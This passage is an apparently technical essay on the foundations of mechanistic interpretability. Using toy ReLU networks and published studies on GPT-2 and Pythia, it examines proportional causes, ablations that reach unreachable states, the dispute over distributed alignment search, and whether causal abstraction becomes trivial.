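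Only "f is greater than 2" is proportional to the refusal. If the outcome were a score equal to f − 2, then f = 3 would be proportional to a score of exactly 1. So, as in the but-for test, the researcher has to specify the outcome. In the second model, the proportional cause is that n1 is greater than 1. There, f can be above 2 without refusal, as with (1, 1, 1), and refusal can occur without f being above 2, as with (2, 0, 0). Proportionality therefore rules out f in the case where Woodward's amendment allowed it.

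*Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* uses the related idea that causes are difference-makers to argue that whether the exclusion principle holds is contingent. In the first model, after a tiny change to n1, the neurons would no longer be exactly (2, 1, 0), but the model would still refuse. The exact state therefore makes no difference to the refusal, whereas f being greater than 2 does, so if either is excluded as a cause, it is the exact state.

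Proportionality has its own serious weakness in a deterministic network, because a perfectly proportional cause always exists. For any layer through which all influence on the output must pass, we can define q as 1 for every activation pattern that leads to refusal and 0 for every other pattern. q is a feature under the neutral definition, and q = 1 is necessary and sufficient for refusal, however complicated the set of patterns is. In the exclusive-or network, the corresponding cause of y = 1 is h1 − 2·h2 = 1, which only repeats the formula for y.

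Directions in trained models are more likely to be approximately proportional. For example, the activation along a direction might exceed its threshold on 95% of the prompts that the model refuses, and the model might refuse 98% of the prompts on which the activation exceeds that threshold. These percentages resemble Bhogal's robustness and precision, and they likewise depend on the choice of prompts. If we count activation patterns instead of prompts, the percentages depend on how much weight we give each pattern, including patterns that no prompt produces.

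## Interventions that produce states the network never reaches

Across its four inputs, the exclusive-or network produces only three hidden-layer activation patterns (h1, h2), called its reachable states: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). On the input a = 1, b = 1, the state is (2, 1) and the output y is 0. Setting h2 to 0 changes the state to (2, 0) and y to 2, neither of which occurs on any of the four inputs.

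Each value of h1 occurs with only one value of h2, so changing h2 alone always produces an unreachable state, whatever the replacement value. Changing h1 alone sometimes produces a reachable one. On the input a = 0, b = 0, setting h1 to 1 gives (1, 0), which the network also reaches on the input a = 0, b = 1. But the effect of −2 per unit of h2 and the conclusion that h2 = 1 is a but-for cause of y = 0 both depend on states that never occur.

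### What an unreachable state can show

There is a good case that the output of 2 is still evidence of how the network ordinarily works. The formula for y contains the term −2·h2, which the network evaluates on every run. On the input a = 1, b = 1, this term lowers y from 2 to 0. Setting h2 to 0 removes the term and changes nothing else, so the result measures the term's contribution in the unaltered run. Experiments on reachable states can't provide this information, because they can't distinguish this network from one that computes y = h1·(2 − h1), which does not use h2 and returns 0 at (2, 0).

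The case against starts from the fact that the inputs put no constraint on what happens at (2, 0). Suppose we add a unit d to the original network:

d = ReLU(h1 − h2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2 + 10·d

At each reachable state d is 0, so the outputs are the same as before on every input. But at (2, 0), d is 1 and y is 12. If d had a weight of −2 instead of 10, y would be 0 at (2, 0), and zero ablation of h2 would have no effect on any input. We can therefore choose this weight to make the ablation give any result without changing the network's behaviour. Training would not correct the weight either, because d is always 0 on the data and its weight never affects the error.

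Each argument seems right for one of the two networks. In the original network, the output layer is a single weighted sum, so raising h2 by 1 lowers y by 2 from any state, reachable or not. In the network with d, the ablation switches on a unit that stays off in every ordinary run, and most of the measured effect comes from that unit. A language model has many nonlinear layers after the point of intervention, and a researcher usually can't tell from the weights which case applies.

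### Choosing the replacement value

The replacement values that researchers use answer different questions.

- **Zero.** What would the output be if the feature added nothing to later sums? This makes sense for h2, which is 0 when it is inactive. For a unit whose value always lies between 9 and 11, zero ablation mostly removes a constant.
- **The mean.** What does the network lose when later layers can't tell how this input differs from the average one? The mean of h2 is 1/4, a value that h2 never takes.
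- **A value from another input.** If the second input differs in one chosen respect, how much of that difference reaches the output through the feature? If the researcher picks the second input at random, the question is how much the output depends on the feature having the right value for the current input.
- **An optimised constant.** How well can the rest of the network do without information from the feature? The researcher searches for the constant that keeps the outputs closest to the original ones on average, so that a badly chosen constant doesn't exaggerate the damage.

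For h2, the average change in y over the four equally likely inputs is as follows.

| Replacement for h2 | Average absolute change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| its mean, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| its value on a random input | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| an optimised constant | 0.5 (the constant is 0) | 0.75 (the constant is 1/4) |

Zero ablation does less damage than mean ablation if we average absolute changes, but more if we average squared changes. The constant that does the least damage also depends on which average we use. Replacing h2 with its value from another input ensures that h2 is 0 or 1, but it still produces the combination of h2 = 0 and h1 = 2, which the network never reaches on its own.

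Whether an intervention has any effect can depend on the replacement value. In the network with a reserve unit, setting the main unit m to 0 never changes y = m + r, because the reserve r = ReLU(a − m) makes up the difference. But if a can be 1 or 3 and we run the input a = 1 with the value of m from a = 3, then m is 3 and r is 0. This raises y from 1 to 3, because r can't go negative to cancel the excess.

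Published results vary in the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit's score changes with the ablation method. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a single component of GPT-2 Small on the task that Asiaee used, in which the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the recipient's name, "Mary". They replaced the activation of the MLP in layer 8 with its activation on a second prompt, which had the first two names in the opposite order, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. Replacing the whole activation increased the preference by 8%, while replacing only its component along one learned direction reduced the preference by 46.7%. The MLP therefore looks useless or important for the task depending on which vector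 replaces its activation.

### The dispute over patching directions

Makelov and colleagues found their direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. To patch along a unit vector v, the researcher computes the activation's component along v on the current input, p, and on the other input, p′, then adds (p′ − p)v to the current activation. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same.

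Makelov and colleagues explain how such a patch can mislead with a small network. It takes a number x and computes three hidden units and an output:

u1 = x, u2 = 0, u3 = x
y = 0·u1 + 2·u2 + 1·u3

The output is always x, and the signal seems to travel through u3. u1 carries x but has a weight of 0, so it is called disconnected. u2 is called dormant because it could affect the output but never varies. Suppose x is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and we patch from an input with x = 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5).

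| Direction patched | State after the patch | y |
|---|---|---|
| u1 alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| u2 alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| u3 alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| u1 and u2 in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works because u1 + u2 is 1 on one input and 5 on the other. The patch raises this sum by 4 along the chosen direction by adding 2 to each unit. u1 never affects the output, but the change to u2 adds 4 to it. The output is then what it would be if x were 5, although u2 never carries information about x.

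They argue that this is what happened in layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They ran the same test on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Removing the part of the learned direction that has no effect on the relevant attention heads reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which suggests that the effect depends on where the layer is in the network rather than on what it has learned.

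Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the small network and found that u3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also fails it. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises y only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

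The 20% depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Restoring it to length 1 removes the loss, because the patch then gives y = 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. But at length 1 the direction that combines u1 and u2 also keeps its full effect, because in a network with one output the part that remains always points along the output weights. With the shorter vectors, that direction keeps 40%, more than u3 does. At either length, then, the test can't tell the two directions apart correctly in the example meant to illustrate it. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the remaining part can point in any of 768 dimensions.

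Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the direction in layer 8 made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter even if it cannot change the answer alone. They had also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it complete a fact wrongly, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it could succeed just by returning the other fact's answer. This is a serious weakness of that experiment, but not of the one on names, which was tested on new names and sentences.

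The two sides largely agree about what the small network computes. Makelov and colleagues concede that we could also describe u1 and u2 as two directions whose effects cancel. Patching along the sum of the units raises y by 4, and patching along their difference lowers it by 4. They show that if we rotate the axes, the combined direction plays the role of u3. They still think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2, since it would have to be almost exact in many layers, including layers with random weights. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

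Reachability doesn't favour either side. The small network reaches only states of the form (x, 0, x). The patch that combines u1 and u2 produces a state outside this set, but so does the patch on u3 alone, which gives (1, 0, 5). Wu and colleagues claim that patches from other inputs produce reachable states by construction, but this is true only of patches that replace the whole state.

### Measuring the divergence

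Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single coordinates will eventually produce states the network never reaches, for almost any shape of the natural activations. Suppose the activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The only shapes for which this doesn't happen are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of coordinates is already possible.

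Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered activations diverge from natural ones under three methods: shifting activations along the difference between two class averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. With each method, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other. They note that this doesn't show the methods' conclusions are wrong.

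Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it leaves the result of later computation unchanged, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. In the exclusive-or network, adding 2 to h1 and 1 to h2 never changes y, because 2 − 2·1 = 0. On the input a = 0, b = 1, this gives the unreachable state (3, 1), and y is still 1. The divergence is harmless to a claim about the output, but not to one about h2's contribution, which has changed from 0 to −2. In the network with the extra unit d, the same change makes d equal to 1 and y equal to 11, so it is pernicious there. They accept that whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

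One attempt to reduce this risk added a term to the alignment's training loss that penalises altered activations for being far from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. The penalty is a sensible precaution, but activations close to natural ones can still be unreachable.

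The distinction is hard to automate. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score other models' answers), fits a normal distribution to a component's natural activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 units from their mean, using a distance that accounts for correlations. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise. In the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, the state (2, 0) has a distance of about 3.3. The library would label zero ablation of h2 pernicious both in the original network, where it measures a real contribution, and in the network with d, where it mostly measures d. Mean ablation on the input a = 0, b = 1 gives the state (1, 1/4), which no input produces, but the library would not flag this state because it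 is the average, at distance 0.

Tanyel and Ayvaz instead compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. They prove that if we divide a state into directions at right angles, the effects of patching each direction separately add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole state. The match is exact in the network with u1, u2 and u3. When x changes from 1 to 5, the sum of u1 and u2 contributes 4, their difference contributes −4 and u3 contributes 4, for the correct total of 4. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state if the remaining directions move the output the opposite way. In this network the largest possible effect of one direction is about 8.3, more than twice the effect of the whole state.

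Training a direction to have a large effect tends to select one that produces states the network never reaches. On a film-review task in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS with its usual objective moved the output about three times as far as replacing the whole final state did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state. They also found places where replacing the whole state had no significant effect but a learned direction did. This effect was usually small and came largely from changing what the attention heads attended to. They don't claim to settle whether such effects are illusions, but their comparison distinguishes the effects a direction can produce from those of the network's own states.

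Even this standard can produce combinations of states that the network never reaches. Replacing the whole state at one word leaves the states at other words unchanged, so later layers receive a mixture of states from two inputs. In the language model Pythia-410m, replacing the states at two words in layer 14 had 120.3% of the effect of switching the entire input. Only replacing the states at every word in a layer guarantees a state that the network reaches.

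### Relevance relative to the allowed changes

The claim that h2 is relevant to y therefore has a definite meaning only once we state which new values h2 may take and what else may change with it. On the input a = 1, b = 1, where y is normally 0, the options are as follows.

| Allowed changes to h2 | New state | y |
|---|---|---|
| to any number, with h1 fixed | (2, any number) | any number |
| to another value it takes on some input, with h1 fixed | (2, 0) | 2 |
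| to its mean, with h1 fixed | (2, 1/4) | 1.5 |
| only to reachable states, with h1 fixed | none | none |
| only to reachable states, with h1 free to change | (0, 0) or (1, 0) | 0 or 1 |

Allowing only changes that end in reachable states avoids activating pathways that the network never uses, but it also rules out changing h2 on any input while h1 is fixed. If relevance requires an allowed change that alters the output, h2 is irrelevant, despite its weight of −2. The unit h1 remains relevant, because the change from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is allowed and raises y from 0 to 1. Screening off gives the same asymmetry.

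If we let h1 change as well, h2 can go from 1 to 0, but we can't attribute the result to h2. The output becomes 0 or 1 depending on which reachable state we choose, and the network that computes y = h1·(2 − h1) gives the same results without using h2. The same problem arises for any layer through which all influence on the output passes. Setting such a layer to a reachable state gives the same output as running the network on an input that produces that state, so we learn nothing we couldn't learn by observing the network on that input.

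The rule also excludes too much in the dispute over directions. It forbids the misleading patch on u1 and u2, but it also forbids the patch on u3, so we can't use it to confirm the one pathway that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. We could relax the rule to allow states within some distance of the reachable ones, but we would have to choose that distance ourselves because the network doesn't determine it.

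Which changes to consider depends on the purpose. The state (2, 0) is irrelevant to how the output varies over ordinary inputs, but an engineer who plans to control the network by overwriting h2 needs to know the output at (2, 0), because the overwrite will put the network in that state.

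## Choosing the features and the risk of triviality

An engineer who plans to overwrite h2 has already decided that h2 is one of the network's variables. Every criterion so far depends on such a decision, and the decision can change the result, as it did when we added two units to the saturating network's list of variables.

In the small networks, the neurons were the obvious features to list. Researchers who study trained networks have largely moved on from single neurons, but they haven't agreed on a replacement. Mueller and colleagues find that most studies in the field rely on ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation. If researchers may propose any list of features, they need a test that separates good lists from bad ones. The leading candidate is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose as a theoretical foundation for interpretability (*Causal Abstraction*,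 2025).

### Matching a simple model to a network

The researcher starts with a simple causal model of how a network might solve its task. To add three whole numbers x, y and z, for example, a model could compute S = x + y and then return S + z. The researcher then looks for S inside the network. Take this network, whose inputs are never negative:

n1 = ReLU(x + y + 2z)
n2 = ReLU(x + y)
output = (n1 + n2)/2

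The output is always x + y + z, and n2 always equals S. That makes n2 informative about S, but we still have to check whether setting n2 has the effect the simple model predicts for setting S.

An *alignment map* says which network states count as which values of S. It describes the hidden layer in new coordinates, some of which stand for S while the rest cover whatever else the layer contains. The map has to be invertible, so that a researcher who changes a coordinate can work out which activations to write into the network. Here are two candidates:

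- **Map A** uses the neurons themselves as coordinates. S is n2, and the remainder is n1.
- **Map B** also reads S from n2, but its remainder is (n1 − n2)/2, which always equals z.

The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then mapping always gives the same result as mapping and then intervening. In symbols,

τ(network after i) = simple model after ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i, where τ translates network states into values of the simple model's variables and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model.

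The allowed interventions are usually *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches on the coordinates that stand for a variable. For example, if the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 1), the simple model takes S = 9 from the source, keeps z = 3 from the base, and returns 12.

| Run | (n1, n2) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base input | (9, 3) | 6 |
| Source input | (11, 9) | 10 |
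| Base input with S patched under map A | (9, 9) | 9 |
| Base input with S patched under map B | (15, 9) | 12 |

Only map B gives the right answer. Both maps take S from the same neuron, so they would give the same value for it on every unaltered run. When S is changed, however, map A leaves the other copy of x + y, in neuron n1, at its old value, while map B holds z fixed and lets n1 change with S.

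*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts. Map B scores 100%. Under map A, the output is z plus the average of the two sums, which is right only when the base and source have the same x + y. If x and y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, two random inputs have the same sum 3/8 of the time, so map A scores 37.5%. Like an average effect, this score depends on which inputs the researcher pairs. Map A would score 0% if the sums differed in every pair and 100% if they were always equal.

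For larger networks, researchers usually train the map. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed direction in GPT-2, adjusts the map until the network's answers after interchange interventions match the simple model's as often as possible.

### A map for every algorithm

Philosophers found a similar problem with the idea that a physical system computes something if its states correspond to a program's states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that such a correspondence is far too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write that many philosophers expected causal and counterfactual requirements to solve the problem. Causal abstraction imposes such requirements, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that they are not enough.

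Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different states.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

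Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under interchange interventions, as long as the alignment map can be any invertible function.

The exclusive-or network is small enough to show how the proof works. We add the unused unit h3 = ReLU(a) again, so that all four inputs produce different states. We also count an output above 1/2 as the answer 1 and any other output as 0. The map gives each state two codes, s and t, and either code alone is enough to identify the input. (With three neurons an invertible map needs a third code, which can repeat t.)

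| a | b | (h1, h2, h3) | Answer | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose we want the network to match an algorithm that copies a into a variable P and then returns 1 if P differs from b. We let s stand for P. An interchange from the input a = 1, b = 0 into the input a = 0, b = 1 produces the codes s = 2 and t = 1. Here s = 2 means that P is 1, and t = 1 means that b is 1, so the algorithm returns 0. No input produces this pair of codes, so we can decide which activations it stands for. We choose (4, 2, 0), because h1 − 2·h2 is then 0.

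Now consider an algorithm in which P records whether both inputs are 1. It returns 0 if P is 1, and otherwise returns 1 if at least one input is 1. After the same interchange, P is 0 and the base input still contains a 1, so this algorithm returns 1. We therefore let the same pair of codes stand for (5, 2, 0), which gives 1. We can choose activations in this way for each of the twelve mixed pairs of codes, so both algorithms score 100% on the same network.

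The general proof uses the same idea. There are more real numbers than inputs, so one coordinate can hold a separate code for every input, and each answer has more than enough unused states. The states used in the proof are usually unreachable.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Without h3, the inputs a = 0, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 0 both produce the state (1, 0), and no map can recover a from it. A network that discards information therefore rules out some algorithms. But large networks seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. In a small trained network, they compared the states for 1,280,000 inputs and found no two alike. The third assumption can fail, because some language models can't produce certain tokens from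 any state, but such tokens seem to be rare.

### When the map does the computing

In the example, the map carried out the algorithm's computation, and the network performed only a subtraction. The map decoded P and b, calculated what the algorithm would return, and produced activations that the output layer would turn into that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a map can learn to do this from data. In one task, the network receives four lists of four numbers and must output whether the first two lists have the same relation (same or different) as the last two. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to more than 99% accuracy and compared three kinds of map. Maps that only pick out neurons generally did worst. Linear maps matched the network to algorithms that compare the lists in pairs, but their accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer. Non-linear maps,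 built from small invertible neural networks, were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. With the most complex of these maps, accuracy was still above 80% for an untrained network with random weights.

The exception was an algorithm that keeps a copy of the whole first list as its variable. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it did not exceed 55% even on its training data. The map that must exist according to the theorem was probably too complicated for the invertible network they used.

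They also used the task about Mary and John, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached almost 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

An untrained model can't identify who receives the drink, so the right answers must come largely from the map. If a researcher applies the map and then its inverse without changing anything in between, the two cancel and the model gives its usual poor answers. But each test of the map includes an interchange, so the inverse map receives a mixture of codes from two sentences and can turn it into activations that happen to produce the right name. (The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained model fails the fifth assumption.) High interchange-intervention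 accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a network unless the map is too limited to supply the answers itself.

### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In the original exclusive-or network, define P = h2, which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and O = h1 − h2, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. The network's output is O − P. Suppose an algorithm computes O and P and returns 1 only if O is 1 and P is 0. It passes every interchange, because O − P is 1 in that case and 0 or −1 in all others.

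We could instead define E = h1 − 2·h2, which is the finished answer. An algorithm that computes E in one step and then copies it to the output also passes every interchange. Both maps are linear and score 100%. Under one explanation, the network combines two partial results in its output layer, while under the other it already has the answer by then. A defender of causal abstraction can accept both as descriptions of one network in different coordinates, but then a perfect score doesn't show which layer computes the answer.

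In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that this is a general problem for interpretability. Researchers may start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out, or start with a circuit and ask what its parts do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found that neither strategy leads to a unique answer. The same network can match many algorithms, and an algorithm can match different parts of it.

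Sun and Toneva respond by asking the easier question of whether two networks share an explanation, without identifying what it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task. They then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's. If a network resembles its own variants no more than the other network, the score is near 1. If it always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

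They tested the method on networks whose workings they had designed to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each had 100 variants. Networks with the same design got high scores against one another. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting designs. On the task about Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 against one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

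The results suggest that activations contain evidence about algorithms that input–output behaviour does not. But the method still depends on a choice of features. It needs an earlier analysis to identify the components that don't matter, and its measure of similarity allows only linear conversions. Sun and Toneva also make each explanation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one leads to absurd equivalences.

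### Linear maps

The most common remedy for triviality is to allow only linear maps, whose coordinates are weighted sums of neurons. This rules out some of the matches that arbitrary codes made possible. Take again the exclusive-or network with h3, and the algorithm that copies a into P. Under a linear map, an interchange changes y by a fixed weighted sum of the differences between the source and base activations. Let g1 and g3 be the weights for h1 and h3. (The three inputs below all have h2 = 0.)

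| Base (a, b) | Source (a, b) | Answer required | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | g1 ≤ 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | g1 + g3 > 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 + g3 ≤ 1/2 |

The last condition makes g3 at most −1/2, so the middle condition requires g1 to be greater than 1, which contradicts the first. So no linear map can make this algorithm pass every test. The algorithm that uses O and P still passes.

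Sutter and colleagues' better evidence for linear maps comes from networks that they trained to use a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of lists, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two does. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. A rival algorithm checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, and answers yes only if both checks succeed. In the second layer of a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect score and its rival about 75%. When they trained a network to use the rival instead, the rival got a perfect score and the first algorithm got about 65%. With non-linear maps, the differences almost disappeared.

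This experiment shows that linear maps can identify the right algorithm when the network stores its variables linearly. But Sutter and colleagues trained these networks to store the variables in particular neurons, so it doesn't show that the same is true of networks trained in the ordinary way.

The main argument for linearity is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Harding made the same argument for linear probes. This fact about the network doesn't imply that every variable is linear, because a network can use several layers to extract one. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form. They add that, as of 2025, nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained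 large language model. This is only moderate evidence that such variables don't exist, since most searches have looked for linear ones.

Researchers must also choose which linear maps to allow. Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations and reflections, which keep the coordinates at right angles. No map of this kind works for the network that adds three numbers. A patch on S must be unaffected by differences in z, and z affects only n1, so the patch would have to lie along n2. That is map A, which failed. A researcher who searched only these maps would therefore conclude that the network has no variable S, although map B finds it exactly.

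Linear maps can also be too permissive. They allow the patch on u1 and u2 that Makelov and colleagues consider misleading. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can supply part of the answer too. In their tests on the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition.

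### Simple maps

We could allow non-linear maps and prefer the simplest one that works. For the largest Pythia model, only complex maps fitted the algorithm early in training, but maps with one or two layers eventually fitted it perfectly. This change reflects something about the model, since the algorithm and the task stayed the same.

It is hard to say how simple a map must be. Researchers faced the same question with probes, because a complex enough classifier can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. They tried controlling for a probe's ability to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how briefly they could describe it. Sutter and colleagues report that these efforts never settled the question.

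A map's simplicity also depends on the language we use to describe it. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but no polynomial can. Conversely, the square of x is a very short polynomial, but a network of ReLU units can only approximate it. It seems reasonable to measure a map by the kind of units in the network, because the measure then reflects what later layers could compute. The researcher must still choose the maximum size.

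A comparison with untrained networks gives a less arbitrary limit on the map's size. If a map with eight layers scores almost 100% on a model with random weights, the same score on a trained model gives no reason to think that the trained model uses the algorithm. If a smaller map succeeds only on the trained model, training must have made some difference. But that difference may not be the algorithm, since training could make many variables easier to read.

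Simplicity can also favour the wrong explanation. In the exclusive-or network, the algorithm that computes E and copies it has one variable and a linear map, so it is at least as simple as the algorithm with O and P. Any layer that feeds directly into a single weighted sum has such a coordinate. Like the perfectly proportional cause of refusal, this coordinate restates the output without explaining how the network computes it.

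### New inputs

The map in the proof is a lookup table, so it gives no output for inputs missing from the table. Requiring a map to work on new inputs should therefore exclude it. Whether this works depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main language-model experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on sentences that had not appeared in training, and maps for untrained models still scored almost perfectly. But the training and test sentences contained the same names. When the test sentences contained only new names, the researchers could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

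This is the clearest evidence in their study that a restriction can distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't. The restriction is also well justified, because an explanation of how a model handles names should apply to names the researcher hasn't tried. It constrains how the map performs, not its form, so it leaves open whether the network stores its variables linearly.

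An explanation can also be wrong without failing on any input in the chosen range. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose that the two inputs are always equal. A simple model has three variables, where Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We align Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5.

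The alignment attributes the output to the wrong input, but it passes the tests. For instance, on the input X1 = 0, X2 = 0, setting X3 to 1 makes X5 equal to 1. The map translates this to Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1, which is what the simple model gives when we set Y2 to 1. The mistake appears only if the inputs can differ. With X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the output is 1, but the simple model starts from Y1 = 0 and predicts 0.

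A commenter on the post suggests attaching the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation. The author replies that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right if the purpose is to find out what the output depends on. Someone who only needs to predict the model's output on inputs where X1 = X2 could accept the conditional explanation.

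No finite set of new inputs removes the problem entirely. Another commenter shows that for any model and any explanation that fits it, we can build a second model that behaves identically on all the inputs considered so far but doesn't fit the explanation on one more input. The network and the map determine whether the map succeeds on a given input, but the researcher decides which inputs an explanation has to cover.

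### Implementation and representation

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm *only if* the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some invertible change of variables. They don't say that this condition is sufficient, so the theorem doesn't refute their principle, but it does show that the principle alone rules out very little.

One of their examples shows what a further condition would have to do. A circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. It sets B1 to 1 if A1 and A2 match, sets B2 to 1 if A3 and A4 match, and returns 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. Another circuit gives the same answers differently:

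D1 = 1 if A1 and A2 match, and 0 otherwise
D2 = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs
C = D2

D1 has no effect on the output C, but we can still recover both variables of the original circuit by defining B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose all four inputs are 1, so that D1, D2, C, B1 and B2 are all 1. Setting B1 to 0 while keeping B2 at 1 should change C to 0. To do this in the new circuit, we have to set both D1 and D2 to 0, and C does become 0. But it changes only because we overwrote D2, where the circuit stores the answer; overwriting D1 alone leaves C at 1.

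An account of representation might exclude such cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply Harding's three criteria: information, use and possible misrepresentation. They suggest that a part of a network gets its content from the role of the variable it realises. But by their own assessment, B1 meets all three criteria in the new circuit. They accept that what represents the match between A1 and A2 is then not a set of states, and that we have to identify it by the operations that put the circuit into the condition of representing the match.

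This seems too generous. If "use" means that overwriting D1 alone would change the answer, the new circuit doesn't use its comparison of A1 and A2. The comparison counts as used only because the operation on B1 also rewrites D2. The criteria for representation therefore restrict the alignment map only if we have already restricted which operations count as interventions on a variable. They exclude B1 if only ordinary overwrites count, but not if any operation that an invertible map allows also counts.

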